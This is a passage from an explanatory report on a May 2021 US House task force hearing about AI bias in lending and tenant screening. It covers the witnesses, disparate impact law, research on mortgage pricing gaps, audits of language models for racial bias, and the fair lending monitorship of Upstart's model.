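# The May 2021 House hearing on human-centered AI and racial discrimination in housing and lending

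## The hearing, its witnesses and the law they relied on

American lenders began replacing loan officers' judgment with statistical scoring more than fifty years ago. Some now use machine learning, a form of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software finds patterns in past borrowers' records without a person specifying them in advance. Landlords buy similar automated checks on rental applicants. These systems can reach people whom older methods overlooked, but they can also reproduce the racial disparities in the records they are trained on.

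On 7 May 2021 the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary panel of the US House Committee on Financial Services, held a hearing on housing and finance titled "Equitable Algorithms: How Human-Centered AI Can Address Systemic Racism and Racial Justice". According to the official transcript, the House Financial Services Committee's *Equitable Algorithms* (2021), the session ran from noon to 1:24 p.m. Five witnesses testified by video. Each had five minutes to speak before members asked questions, and longer written statements went into the record.

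### The task force and its powers

Maxine Waters, the California Democrat who chaired the full committee, announced the task force in May 2019 and named Bill Foster of Illinois as its chair (Office of Congressman Bill Foster, *Foster Named Chair of Artificial Intelligence Task Force*, 2019). Foster is a physicist and businessman by background, according to a summary of the hearing on JD Supra. The committee had set up the task force by a resolution that no member opposed (Consumer Finance Monitor, *House Financial Services Committee establishes financial technology and artificial intelligence task forces*, 2019). Its mandates were short, and the first ran only to 9 December 2019 (Orrick, *House Financial Services Committee creates fintech, AI task forces*, 2019). Waters renewed the task force for the new Congress in spring 2021 (Crowdfund Insider, *Fintech and AI Task Forces Reauthorized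 for 117th Congress by House Committee*, 2021).

Waters proposed another renewal of the panel that October. Her proposal, the House Financial Services Committee's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Resolution* (2021), lists the panel's functions as holding hearings, conducting investigations, and reporting findings and recommendations to the committee. A hearing puts testimony on the public record and can help lead to a bill or to pressure on an agency. It cannot change the law, bind a regulator or decide whether a company has discriminated. It also does not test evidence as a trial would, since members question whichever witnesses they choose, five minutes at a time, and nobody has to resolve disagreements between witnesses.

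The task force had held an earlier hearing on AI bias in February 2020, also under the main title "Equitable Algorithms", which is recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *Equitable Algorithms* (2021). That panel was more academic, with three university computer scientists, a Brookings Institution fellow and a technology lawyer. Foster opened the hearing by saying that there are dozens of definitions of fairness and that policymakers have to state which they want.

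Philip Thomas of the University of Massachusetts Amherst showed why with a model that predicted university applicants' grades from entrance exams. Standard algorithms predicted grades too high for men and too low for women, a combined bias of about 0.3 grade points. One could call a model fair if its average prediction is the same for both sexes, or if its average error is the same, but no model can meet both definitions when the two groups' real averages differ.

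Foster repeated parts of the 2020 opening almost word for word in 2021, but little of the later hearing dealt with that choice. Its witnesses mostly took their idea of unfairness from lending law.

### What the members wanted

Three days before the hearing, the House Financial Services Committee's Democratic majority staff briefed members in a memorandum with the same title as the hearing, *Equitable Algorithms* (2021). They wrote that AI lending models could expand opportunity and reduce discrimination, but that companies had to test for historical bias or risk making systemic racism worse. They were concerned about limited or incorrect training data and about poor explainability, which means that people cannot properly explain a program's decisions. They added that leaving race out of the data would not solve the problem of bias, because a variable that is neutral on its face but highly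 correlated with race, such as zip code, can act as a proxy for it.

Much of the memorandum concerned regulators, who in the staff's view had struggled to adapt. Five federal financial agencies had just asked lenders and others how they used AI, and the Federal Trade Commission had published guidance on fairness in April. The staff thought unclear standards might lead cautious banks to avoid accurate models for fear of regulatory trouble, and could let bad actors hide behind the lack of rules and the secrecy of proprietary data.

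The remedies under discussion included common standards for building, testing and monitoring models. Some stakeholders also wanted "regulatory sandboxes", which temporarily shield a company from enforcement if it meets certain conditions. Consumer advocates objected that sandboxes could give immunity to firms that harmed people. The staff also raised the no-action letter, a regulator's statement that it does not intend to act against a described product. They added that one company with such a letter later had to accept an outside monitor. Their footnotes show that the company was Upstart, whose chief executive was on the witness list.

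Foster told the panel that AI should meet and then exceed the law's standards of fairness, and should become a tool that "augments and automates fairness" without constant supervision. Anthony Gonzalez of Ohio was the new ranking member, or senior Republican; Barry Loudermilk of Georgia had held the post at the 2020 hearing. Gonzalez accepted that the technology was imperfect because humans had made it, and he wanted it to be transparent and fair. But he warned that "overregulating this industry" could have a chilling effect.

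The two men's views were closer than their opening remarks suggest. When Upstart's chief executive said that using such tools widely and responsibly would require legislation or rulemaking to standardize bias testing, Gonzalez replied that he "couldn't agree more".

Waters used a one-minute opening mainly to encourage Foster. During questions, after one witness had described regulators as short of the staff and resources to detect bias, she asked the witnesses to bring such information to Congress "so that we can now legislate". She said of the agencies, "We have to force them to do better."

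### The five witnesses and their interests

All five witnesses accepted that lending models can discriminate and that better ones could widen access to credit. Each also had a stake in what Congress or the regulators did next.

Stephen Hayes was a partner at Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm that sues over discrimination in housing and lending and also advises companies on testing their algorithms. He had previously worked at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending. His firm was then the independent monitor of the lending model used by Upstart, another witness's company. Upstart had agreed to the monitoring with two advocacy groups after a dispute over its use of education data. Hayes did not mention this role in his opening remarks, and his written statement cites the monitor's first report, then three weeks old, only in footnotes.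 When Representative Ayanna Pressley asked about Upstart, he explained the role but declined to give a view on the company because the work was unfinished.

Melissa Koide had founded FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies new data and technology in finance. FinRegLab had already tested whether cash flow in a person's bank account helps to predict repayment. In April 2021 it had announced a study, with researchers from Stanford's business school, of tools intended to explain machine-learning credit models. Koide had no product to sell, but she suggested in her written statement that Congress earmark some federal AI research money for work on financial services, which could benefit organizations like FinRegLab.

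Lisa Rice led the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organization that had sued Facebook over housing advertisements. In the settlement, Facebook agreed to work with the alliance to develop fair housing training for Facebook employees. Rice's recommendations to Congress included similar training.

The remaining two witnesses ran companies. Kareem Saleh's firm, FairPlay, sold "fairness-as-a-service", software that looks for bias in a lender's decisions and for ways to reduce it. Saleh asked Congress and regulators to ensure that more lenders test more of their models for fairness, and do so more often, which would also enlarge FairPlay's market. Dave Girouard was co-founder and chief executive of Upstart, whose AI model banks and credit unions had used to make more than $9 billion of personal loans in seven years. Upstart had held a no-action letter from the CFPB since 2017, the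 first the agency issued. Girouard wanted clearer rules so that more banks would adopt such technology.

The figures on how well the commercial products worked therefore came from the people selling them, though this doesn't make their testimony false. No witness represented a regulator or a traditional bank, and none testified as a borrower or tenant whom an algorithm had turned down.

### The law as Hayes described it

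Most of the legal terms came from two federal statutes. In the written statement *Equitable Algorithms*, Hayes (2021) explained that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers nearly all lending, including loans to businesses, and that the Fair Housing Act covers housing, including loans for residential property. Both forbid discrimination based on characteristics such as race, national origin, religion and sex.

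Disparate treatment, the more familiar kind of violation, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender commits it by adding points to an applicant's score for being white, and may commit it by using a model that contains a close proxy for race. Careful lenders therefore screen for proxies as well as for race.

Disparate impact requires no intent, and the lender need not have considered race at all. Hayes set out the test in three steps:

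1. A neutral policy disproportionately harms members of a protected group.
2. The policy does not advance a legitimate interest.
3. If it does advance one, a less discriminatory way to serve that interest exists.

The first step is always necessary. After that, either the second or the third is enough to make the policy unlawful.

Suppose a lender requires five years of credit history and approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants but 360 of 1,000 Black applicants. Dividing the Black approval rate by the white rate gives what analysts call the adverse impact ratio, here 0.6; a ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. The lender answers that people with long credit histories repay more reliably, and predicting repayment is a legitimate interest. But suppose a record of on-time rent payments predicts repayment just as well, and a model built on it would approve 600 white and 480 Black applicants, raising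 the ratio to 0.8. On Hayes's account, the five-year rule is then unlawful because a less discriminatory alternative serves the lender's interest equally well.

The comparison between groups matters even when both groups gain. If a new model raised approvals to 800 white and 400 Black applicants, more people in both groups would get loans, but the ratio would fall to 0.5. Hayes made the general point that wider access to credit can still entrench inequality if lenders distribute it unequally. This is relevant to Girouard's testimony, much of which concerned how many more borrowers Upstart's model approved.

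Hayes thought that these rules "translate well" to machine learning, and could point to banks that had tested their models for years. But Foster had remarked in 2020 that turning such laws into working models was harder than it sounded. Koide reported in *Equitable Algorithms* that firms were unsure whether traditional fair lending analysis and the ban on using protected characteristics in a model suited the new methods. Hayes also called testing uneven and often nonexistent, and warned that the law was much less clear outside credit and housing, for example in debt collection or opening checking accounts.

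All of this describes the law in 2021, and the federal position on disparate impact has since changed.

### What "human-centered" meant

The phrase "human-centered" AI, from the hearing's subtitle, appears only in the titles of the transcript and the staff memorandum, and neither document defines it. Hayes, Koide and Rice did not define it in their written statements. It could mean AI that serves people's interests or AI that leaves people in charge of decisions. Foster's hope for fairness that runs without supervision fits the first meaning much better than the second. Loudermilk had been closer to the second in 2020, when he urged policymakers to watch systems that act automatically on the output of other systems, because these can remove the human element from a decision.

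The witnesses offered working practices instead of a definition. Rice (2021), in *Equitable Algorithms*, called for reviewing systems for bias at every stage, from the choice of data to monitoring after release, as well as fair housing training for staff and more diverse teams. The argument for diverse teams rested partly on the experience of Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist who found that facial recognition worked for her white friends but not for her. Rice's statement mentions human oversight only as one item in a list of controls that the European Union had proposed for high-risk AI, a category that included credit scoring.

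Koide was concerned about the applicant. A lender that refuses credit, or offers worse terms, because of a credit report must send an adverse action notice that lists up to four main reasons, and accurate reasons are hard to produce when a model has hundreds of interacting variables. Many lenders use a second model to explain the first, and then have to decide whether they can trust the second. Koide also wrote that fairness is "not just a mathematical problem" and that what it should mean has to be settled through policy processes.

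No witness proposed returning individual loan decisions to loan officers. Koide cited research suggesting that the move away from subjective decisions had led lenders to treat similar applicants more consistently. Hayes advised lenders to check the points where staff still exercise discretion, since human judgment can be biased too. Girouard went furthest toward automation and wanted a separate system to monitor the lending model. He described automated tests for bias that covered every applicant on Upstart's platform. He said the tests were developed with input from the CFPB, which received the results each quarter.

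## Market studies and individual cases on mortgages and tenant screening

Upstart's automated tests covered one company's model. Rice was more concerned about the records from which lenders and landlords build all such models.

### How Rice thought bias gets in

Rice (2021) began with people missing from the data. Payday lenders and check cashers do not report on-time payments to the credit bureaus, so a customer who always repays them builds no record. Lenders also don't learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid. A model trained only on approved borrowers may therefore score applicants from often-rejected groups inaccurately, or be unable to score them at all.

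Other records exist but reflect past discrimination. From 1934 to 1962, the federal government backed more than $120 billion of mortgages, and less than 2 percent of the loans went to people of color. Rice also cited a 2018 Brookings Institution study of appraisals, in which homes in mostly Black neighborhoods were valued 23 percent lower than homes in mostly white ones, even after the researchers accounted for the houses' features and local amenities. Software trained on those appraisals would learn the lower values.

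Rice's third concern was feedback loops. If an online platform shows an advertisement mainly to men, more men click on it because more men have seen it. The platform's software then counts those clicks as evidence of men's interest and shows the advertisement to still more men. Rice thought mortgage pricing worked in a similar way, because Black and Latino borrowers live farther from banks, shop around less for loans and so pay more. This is an unfair price with a structural cause, but it is a weaker example of a feedback loop, because the higher prices would also have to reduce shopping further, and Rice gave no evidence that they do.

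Companies that do not test their models for racial discrimination will not notice it. Some cannot test properly because they have no data on applicants' race.

Rice wrote that all the technologies used in housing and credit contain bias because they were created with tainted data. The examples can't support a claim that broad, and several come from hiring or policing. But economists have tested parts of the argument in the mortgage market.

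### People without a credit score

Koide said that about 20 percent of US adults had too little credit history for the most widely used models to score them. The share was nearly 30 percent for Black and Hispanic adults and about 16 percent for white and Asian adults. Rice added that almost 40 percent of Black adults in Detroit were "credit invisible", meaning they had no credit record.

Koide's figures trace back to a 2015 CFPB report that used records from December 2010. They combine people who have no credit record with people whose record is too thin or too old to score. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB: 25-Million-Plus Americans Deemed "Credit Invisible"* reports that about 15 percent of Black and Hispanic consumers had no record, and another 13 and 12 percent respectively had an unscorable one. Among white consumers, 9 percent had no record and 7 percent had an unscorable one.

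In June 2025 the CFPB corrected its estimate of how many adults were credit invisible in 2010 from 25.9 million (11.0 percent) to 13.5 million (5.8 percent) (Kambara and Luce, 2025, *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*). The original data had left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts.

Most of the people removed from the invisible group had files that still could not be scored, so the combined share for 2010 fell only from about 19 percent to about 18, still close to Koide's 20 percent. The bigger problem with that figure was the age of the data. By December 2020, five months before the hearing, 2.7 percent of adults had no record and 9.8 percent had an unscored one, for a total of about one adult in eight. Members were told one in five. Kambara and Luce did not publish a new breakdown by race,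 so their work does not show whether the gap of 30 to 16 has narrowed.

### Would better prediction help?

*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that widely used credit scores are noisier predictors of default for historically under-served groups.

A made-up example shows why noise in credit scores can hurt a group even when its members repay as often as anyone else. Two groups of 100 applicants each have an average default risk of 10 percent, and a lender accepts risks up to 8 percent. In the first group, a precise score separates 80 people with a 2 percent risk from 20 with a 42 percent risk, and the lender approves the 80. In the second, the score does not distinguish between applicants, so everyone appears to have a 10 percent risk and the lender approves nobody.

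Blattner and Nelson traced most of the noise to the credit data, particularly thin files. Much less came from how the scoring model fitted the data or from the ban on using race in it. They then built an economic model of the US mortgage market and estimated that making scores equally precise across groups would remove about half of the disparity in approval rates. That estimate came from a simulation, and no lender had tried it in practice. The findings support Rice's point about missing data. They also mean that a better algorithm using the same credit files might not achieve much, which is why Koide favored adding information such as bank-account cash flow.

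In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues predicted default on US mortgages with traditional statistical models and with machine learning, then estimated how lenders using each would approve and price loans. As Koide summarized the work for the task force, machine learning would modestly raise approvals of Black and Hispanic applicants but widen price differences between groups, because it would rate many minority applicants as riskier than the older models did.

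This could happen in two ways. A flexible model may capture real relationships that a simpler one misses, such as a low credit score mattering more when combined with a large loan. Or it may infer an applicant's race from other variables, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. They attributed most of the change to flexibility. If they are right, screening a model for proxies would leave much of the wider price gap in place. Lenders would still have to decide whether the model's greater accuracy justifies that gap, which is a question under the disparate impact test that Hayes described.

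### The $765 million overcharge

Rice said twice in the statement that borrowers of color are overcharged by $765 million a year, both times in discussing lenders that price loans by algorithm. The figure came from a 2019 draft of a paper by four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A journal published the paper after the hearing as *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022).

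Lenders normally charge riskier borrowers more, so a raw gap in interest rates doesn't show discrimination. The Berkeley team avoided this problem by studying loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee against default. These government-sponsored companies buy mortgages from lenders and price the guarantee by credit score and by the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers in the same cell of this pricing grid present the lender with the same credit risk, so if the Black or Latino borrower still pays a higher rate, default risk cannot be the reason.

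In the team's October 2018 draft, the gap was 6 to 9 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Eight basis points on a $200,000 loan come to about $160 a year. The estimated national total was $250 million to $500 million a year in that draft, $765 million in the version Rice used, and "over $450 million" in the published article.

The total also covers the whole market, while Rice's wording makes it sound like the cost of algorithms. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Bartlett and colleagues found that disparities at FinTech lenders, which take applications online and rely on algorithms, were similar to those at other lenders. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), disparities at FinTech lenders were smaller for mortgages issued in 2009–2015 and for refinancing in 2018–2019. So the study is poor evidence that automation made pricing worse, though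 it suggests that removing the loan officer did not make pricing equal.

Two Federal Reserve economists, Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), had already published a serious challenge to the overcharge finding in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* They objected that the Berkeley team could not see borrowers' "discount points." Borrowers can pay these points upfront, each worth 1 percent of the loan, to get a lower interest rate, or they can accept a higher rate and receive cash toward their closing costs. A borrower who paid a higher rate might therefore have paid less at the start.

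Bhutta and Hizmo joined FHA records of home-purchase loans from 2014 and 2015 to federal data on borrowers' race and to pricing data from the Optimal Blue platform. Before any adjustment, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid interest rates about 8 and 10 basis points higher than white borrowers. Among similar borrowers at the same lender, the gap was only 2 or 3 basis points, and Black and Hispanic borrowers' lower upfront payments offset it. At any given interest rate, lenders offered all groups virtually the same terms.

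They did find that lenders earned slightly more from Black borrowers, about $130 a loan, because loans with high rates and low upfront costs are more profitable whoever takes them. They could not rule out that lenders steer minority borrowers toward such loans, but they thought differences in borrowers' cash and preferences were a more likely explanation, partly because Asian borrowers paid the most upfront and got the lowest rates.

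The Berkeley draft that Bhutta and Hizmo criticized dealt with loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so their results on FHA loans did not directly test its figures. The published Berkeley article also reports higher rates for Black and Latino borrowers on FHA loans, and its data include the years Bhutta and Hizmo studied, so their results challenge those findings more directly. Bhutta and Hizmo showed that a gap in interest rates is not enough to establish discrimination.

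Later researchers with data on points still found gaps. In *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?*, Zhang and Willen showed that the usual comparisons can contradict each other. Minority and white borrowers with the same rate may pay equal closing costs, even though minority borrowers pay a higher rate than white borrowers with equal closing costs. Zhang and Willen instead compared the whole menu of rates and upfront costs that each group seems to have faced, without assuming that the groups have the same preferences. They used data from 2018 and 2019 on conforming mortgages, the kind that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can buy. Black borrowers would have accepted a rate at least 2.0 basis points higher in exchange for white borrowers' menus, and Hispanic borrowers at least 1.5. On a $200,000 loan, 2 basis points are worth about $40 a year.

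Popick (2022), in *Did Minority Applicants Experience Worse Lending Outcomes in the Mortgage Market?*, found larger differences in federal data for 2020. Popick combined the interest rate, points, lender credits and fees into a total cost, and adjusted for credit score, loan size relative to property value and other factors. On a conventional purchase loan of $200,000, Black borrowers paid $1,583 more than white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers paid $1,725 more. On FHA purchase loans, the differences were $541 for Black borrowers and $26 for Hispanic borrowers. These totals assume that borrowers keep the loan for its full term, so they overstate the cost to anyone who sells or refinances sooner. Popick also warned that the differences do not prove discrimination, because lenders consider factors missing from the data, such as employment stability and past bankruptcies.

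A small price gap on conventional loans therefore seems likely, but $765 million is not a reliable estimate of it, and its cause remains unsettled.

### Automated approvals and language models

The strongest recent study of mortgage approvals, as opposed to pricing, is *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025). It used confidential data on mortgage applications, including the recommendations of the automated underwriting systems that most lenders consult. These systems do not take race into account, but they were less likely to approve minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means.

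Such observable risks explained most of the racial gap in lenders' own denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. The automated recommendations reflected other risk factors that the researchers could not see directly, which explained at least some of the remainder. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's summary, the researchers concluded that differential treatment has played a smaller part in recent years than earlier research suggested.

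This is good evidence against the idea that biased loan officers cause most of today's denials, but it doesn't address Rice's complaint about the credit scores themselves. An algorithm that doesn't use race can still pass on the effects of unequal credit records, and adjusting for credit scores in a study treats those effects as legitimate risk.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, may behave differently from older systems because they read applicants' names and other text that those systems ignore. In an early audit described in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, Bowen, Price and colleagues changed the race and credit score on real loan applications and asked the models for a decision. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones.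 Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, also found substantial gaps with simulated applicants. Adjusting the models' internal workings reduced the gaps by 33 percent on average without harming overall performance.

A larger experiment the following year found no such effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. They chose their main test before collecting data. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Their method did detect artificial disparities of known size that they had planted, so the lack of a result was probably not due to an insensitive test. The advantage of being first on a list was as large as any demographic effect they measured.

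Vohra and Ravikiran's study is, because of its design, the more convincing evidence on whether a name alone changes a model's decision. But names can also do harm earlier in the process. *MortarBench* (2026) had seven models check mortgage applicants' bank statements, which included inserted transfers from people with different names. The models classified transfers from English names as foreign in 15.7 percent of cases. The rate was far higher for names in other languages, and was still about half when Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names were written in Latin letters. An applicant could face extra questions about a relative's gift even if no model recommended a denial. All of these studies are laboratory tests, however, and don't record how any lender treated a real borrower.

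### Tenant screening

Members spent little time on renters. Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts asked whether safeguards existed for facial recognition in housing, where smart locks were already common. Rice called the technology an area of "deep and grave concern" but then discussed its use against financial fraud and named no safeguards.

Alma Adams of North Carolina came closest to the subject. Near the end of her time, she said that tenant-screening algorithms harm Black and Latino renters and began to describe Marco Fernandez, a Navy veteran who had tried to rent a home after a deployment. Her time ran out before she finished the story or asked a question.

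RentGrow, a tenant-screening company, issued a report listing Fernandez as a "possible match" with a different person with a similar name on the US Treasury's sanctions list. Fernandez sued and sought to represent other renters with the same kind of false match. In *Fernandez v. RentGrow* (2024), a federal appeals court set aside the order that had let the case proceed as a class action, because there was no evidence that anyone at the apartment complex had read and understood the entry.

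The software erred by matching names too loosely. Such errors are more likely for people who share a surname with many others, as a large proportion of Hispanic Americans do. But as the court pointed out, a false entry in a report does not show that a landlord acted on it.

Rice's written statement devotes one paragraph to tenant screening, specifically CoreLogic's CrimSafe. Rice objected that the system uses arrest records and can penalize people who were never convicted, and that this disproportionately affects Black and Latino applicants.

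The lawsuit over CrimSafe, *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, concerned Mikhail Arroyo, a Latino man severely disabled in an accident. In 2016, his mother asked her landlord to let him move in with her. CrimSafe found a shoplifting charge that predated the accident and that prosecutors had dropped. The staff handling the request saw that he had a disqualifying record, but not what it was, and turned him down.

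After a trial, a federal judge rejected the fair housing claims in 2023, largely because the landlord had chosen the screening criteria and was responsible for the decision. The plaintiffs won only a narrower claim about access to Arroyo's file, and they appealed. Under the judge's reasoning, a company can sell a screening tool that leads a landlord to reject an applicant without being liable for the rejection under the Fair Housing Act.

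Renters did better in a later case against the same company, by then renamed SafeRent Solutions. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher that would have paid much of her rent, but she was refused an apartment after receiving a low SafeRent score. She and other plaintiffs argued that the score relied on credit history, gave no weight to vouchers and so had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the score was discriminatory. The company also accepted five-year limits on scoring voucher holders.

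These cases show how a renter can be harmed, which a national average would not, but they don't show how often it happens. The best figures on frequency are for the underlying court records. Porton, Gromis and Desmond, in *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (2021), examined 3.6 million court records from twelve states and found that on average 22 percent were ambiguous about how the case ended or misrepresented the tenant's history. The rate in screening reports may differ, because screening companies may correct some of these errors or add their own. In 2023, federal regulators accused TransUnion's screening business of adding errors by including sealed eviction cases in its reports and listing single cases more than once. The company agreed to pay $15 million.

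## Tests of lending models: Upstart, its critics and the search for fairer models

Renters and borrowers can usually sue over an automated decision only after it has harmed them. A lender can look for discrimination earlier by testing its own model.

### How a lender tests a model

The procedure Hayes described follows the legal rules on disparate treatment and disparate impact. A lender first excludes race, sex and other protected characteristics from the model, along with close proxies for them. A variable is a close proxy if it helps predict repayment solely or largely because it correlates with a protected characteristic. To check a suspect variable, an analyst can train the model on white applicants only, with and without the variable. If the variable still improves the predictions, it carries information about something other than race.

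The lender then compares outcomes between groups. Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know their applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and neighborhoods. Relman Colfax, Hayes's firm, advised against adjusting this comparison for credit scores when the decision is fully automated, because the adjustment can hide the need for a fairer model.

If the gap is large, the lender has to show that the model serves a business need, such as predicting default. It then searches for a less discriminatory alternative, the step Hayes called key. With older statistical models, analysts add, drop or swap variables. With machine learning, a computer can try many combinations of variables and adjust the settings that govern how the model learns. It can also change the training objective to reward a smaller gap between groups as well as accurate predictions. Hayes thought these extra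 options made searches more effective for machine learning than for older models.

In a hypothetical example, a lender's model approves 300 of 1,000 Black applicants and 500 of 1,000 white applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.60. A search finds a nearly as accurate model that approves 380 of the Black applicants and still approves 500 of the white applicants, which raises the ratio to 0.76. That is still below 0.80, a rule of thumb from employment law, and the stricter 0.90 that many lenders use. Whether the lender must switch depends on how much accuracy it would lose. When Relman Colfax reviewed the law in 2022, neither courts nor agencies had set a limit on that loss.

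### Upstart's approval figures

Upstart gave the most specific numbers at the hearing. *Testimony of Dave Girouard* (2021) reported that over three years the company's model had approved 32 percent more consumers than a "traditional" model would have, at interest rates almost 3.5 percentage points lower. The model had approved 34 percent more Black borrowers, at rates 4 percentage points lower.

These are gains over another model, and Girouard did not give either model's approval rate for any group. If the traditional model approved Black applicants at 60 percent of the overall rate, and both of Girouard's figures describe the same comparison, Upstart's model would approve them at 60 × 1.34 ÷ 1.32, or about 61 percent of the overall rate. Many more Black applicants would get loans, but the gap would hardly change, which Hayes had warned could happen.

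Earlier results fit the same pattern. In a summary the CFPB published in 2019, Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than the traditional one overall, and 23 to 29 percent more within each racial, ethnic and sex group tested. If the adverse impact ratio had been 0.60 under the traditional model, gains in that range could have moved it only to between 0.57 and 0.63. The CFPB did not replicate the analysis.

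As a benchmark for its 2017 application to the CFPB, Upstart designed a hypothetical model to imitate conventional lending. Relman Colfax argued that a traditional model should not be the standard of fairness, because traditional credit scores also have a disparate impact.

The CFPB (2020) described the no-action letter as a statement that staff had no present intent to recommend action against Upstart's automated underwriting under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Girouard went further, presenting it as recognition that Upstart improved access "without introducing unlawful bias".

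A second letter followed in November 2020. It required Upstart to test its model's accuracy and adverse impact by group and to research less discriminatory alternatives, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter to Lending Platform's AI-Driven Underwriting Model*. The letter was due to last 36 months, but the CFPB ended it in June 2022 at Upstart's request. The company wanted to add variables to the model without waiting for the agency to review them.

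### The dispute over education data

Upstart's model considered where applicants had gone to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a test of how this affected borrowers. The group used Upstart's online tool to request quotes on a $30,000 loan to refinance student debt. Every request described a 24-year-old New Yorker with a bachelor's degree and the same job status, income and savings. Only the college differed.

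The hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than the graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, which serves many Hispanic students, would have paid $1,724 more than the New York University graduate.

Upstart replied that the group had made 26 requests over two and a half months using one person's credit report. The company blamed changes in the credit report and in its own model during that time for about half of the price differences. It added that the Howard applicant had received a better rate than about half of the others. The advocacy group answered that the credit score had not changed in any relevant way during the period its findings covered.

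Even on Upstart's account, about $1,750 of the gap between Howard and New York University remained unexplained. The test is reasonable evidence that an applicant's school could change the price of a loan. But it used only one applicant profile and 26 quotes, so it could not show how the model treated Black borrowers overall.

Upstart told senators that it grouped schools by their students' average admission test scores and did not use the individual school. Democratic senators still listed the applicant's school among the model's variables in a review published by Senator Warren's office. Before the monitoring began, Upstart dropped the test scores and grouped schools by their graduates' average income instead.

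Upstart also adjusted its model for schools where at least 80 percent of students belong to the same minority group. Suppose graduates of these schools earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other schools earn $50,000. A minority-serving school whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10 percent above its group's average, so the model treats it like a school in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000. Upstart said that more than 400 schools qualified. But federal law counts a college as Hispanic-serving if at least a quarter of its students are Hispanic, so many such colleges got no adjustment. The monitor did not compare results before and after the changes and could not say whether the changes had reduced any disparity.

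At the hearing, Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts called the advocates' findings "educational redlining" and named a second lender, Stride Funding, that seemed to be doing the same thing. She asked Hayes whether such practices were driving racial inequality. Hayes answered that a model trained on education data could reproduce the disparities in American education, but said this was "not inevitable". Hayes declined to prejudge Upstart.

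Van Taylor, a Texas Republican, then gave Girouard a chance to respond. Girouard said that education data "without question" improved access to credit for Black and Hispanic Americans, and that Upstart's models "certainly are not discriminatory". The first claim does not settle Pressley's complaint, because adding education data could help Black applicants as a group, compared with using credit scores alone, while making loans more expensive for graduates of Howard than for similar graduates of New York University.

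### What the monitor found

Upstart and its critics had agreed in December 2020 to let Relman Colfax test the model. Under the agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), Relman Colfax would look for adverse impacts and for alternatives that would "maintain the Model's predictiveness". Its first report, in April 2021, covered the law and the history of the dispute. The firm published its results six months after the hearing, in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021).

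In the first quarter of 2021, the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below the 0.90 threshold, though the public report does not give the exact figure. Women also had lower approval rates than men, but their ratio was above the threshold. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, but the differences were too small to count under the monitor's rules. *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (Student Borrower Protection Center, 2024), the joint announcement of the final report, later stated simply that the monitor had found no pricing disparities.

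Upstart's own tests for the same quarter, which ended five weeks before Girouard testified, also put Black applicants below 0.90. Such a gap is common in credit models and is not by itself illegal. But it was more relevant to the task force's question than the 34 percent gain, and members did not hear about it.

The monitor found no sign that any single variable was a close proxy for race, but its method could not rule out proxies that a machine-learning model creates by combining variables. The tests also left out people who failed the partner banks' entry requirements, such as a minimum credit score.

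Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the next step, a search for fairer alternatives to the model. The monitor measured accuracy with Upstart's error score, which covers mistakes about default and early repayment. The score varies with the data used for testing, and the monitor calculated that the score from a repeat test would fall within 10 points of the original about 68 percent of the time. It considered a fairer model accurate enough if its average error fell within that range. It discussed two candidates in detail.

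| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score (higher is worse) | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Adverse impact ratio | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Lenders' and investors' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, which performed almost identically to Upstart's model at predicting default alone. It would not have recommended Model 4, whose error was outside the range. But Upstart had already replaced the version under study, so the monitor asked the company to apply the same method to later versions.

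The profit estimates are rough. They assume that Upstart's existing model predicts every borrower's behavior correctly, although the monitor knew that this model and both alternatives overpredicted defaults. They also leave out the money lenders could have made from people the models wrongly rejected. But they are the only public estimates in the dispute of how a fairer version of a working commercial model would affect profits.

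### The disagreement over accuracy

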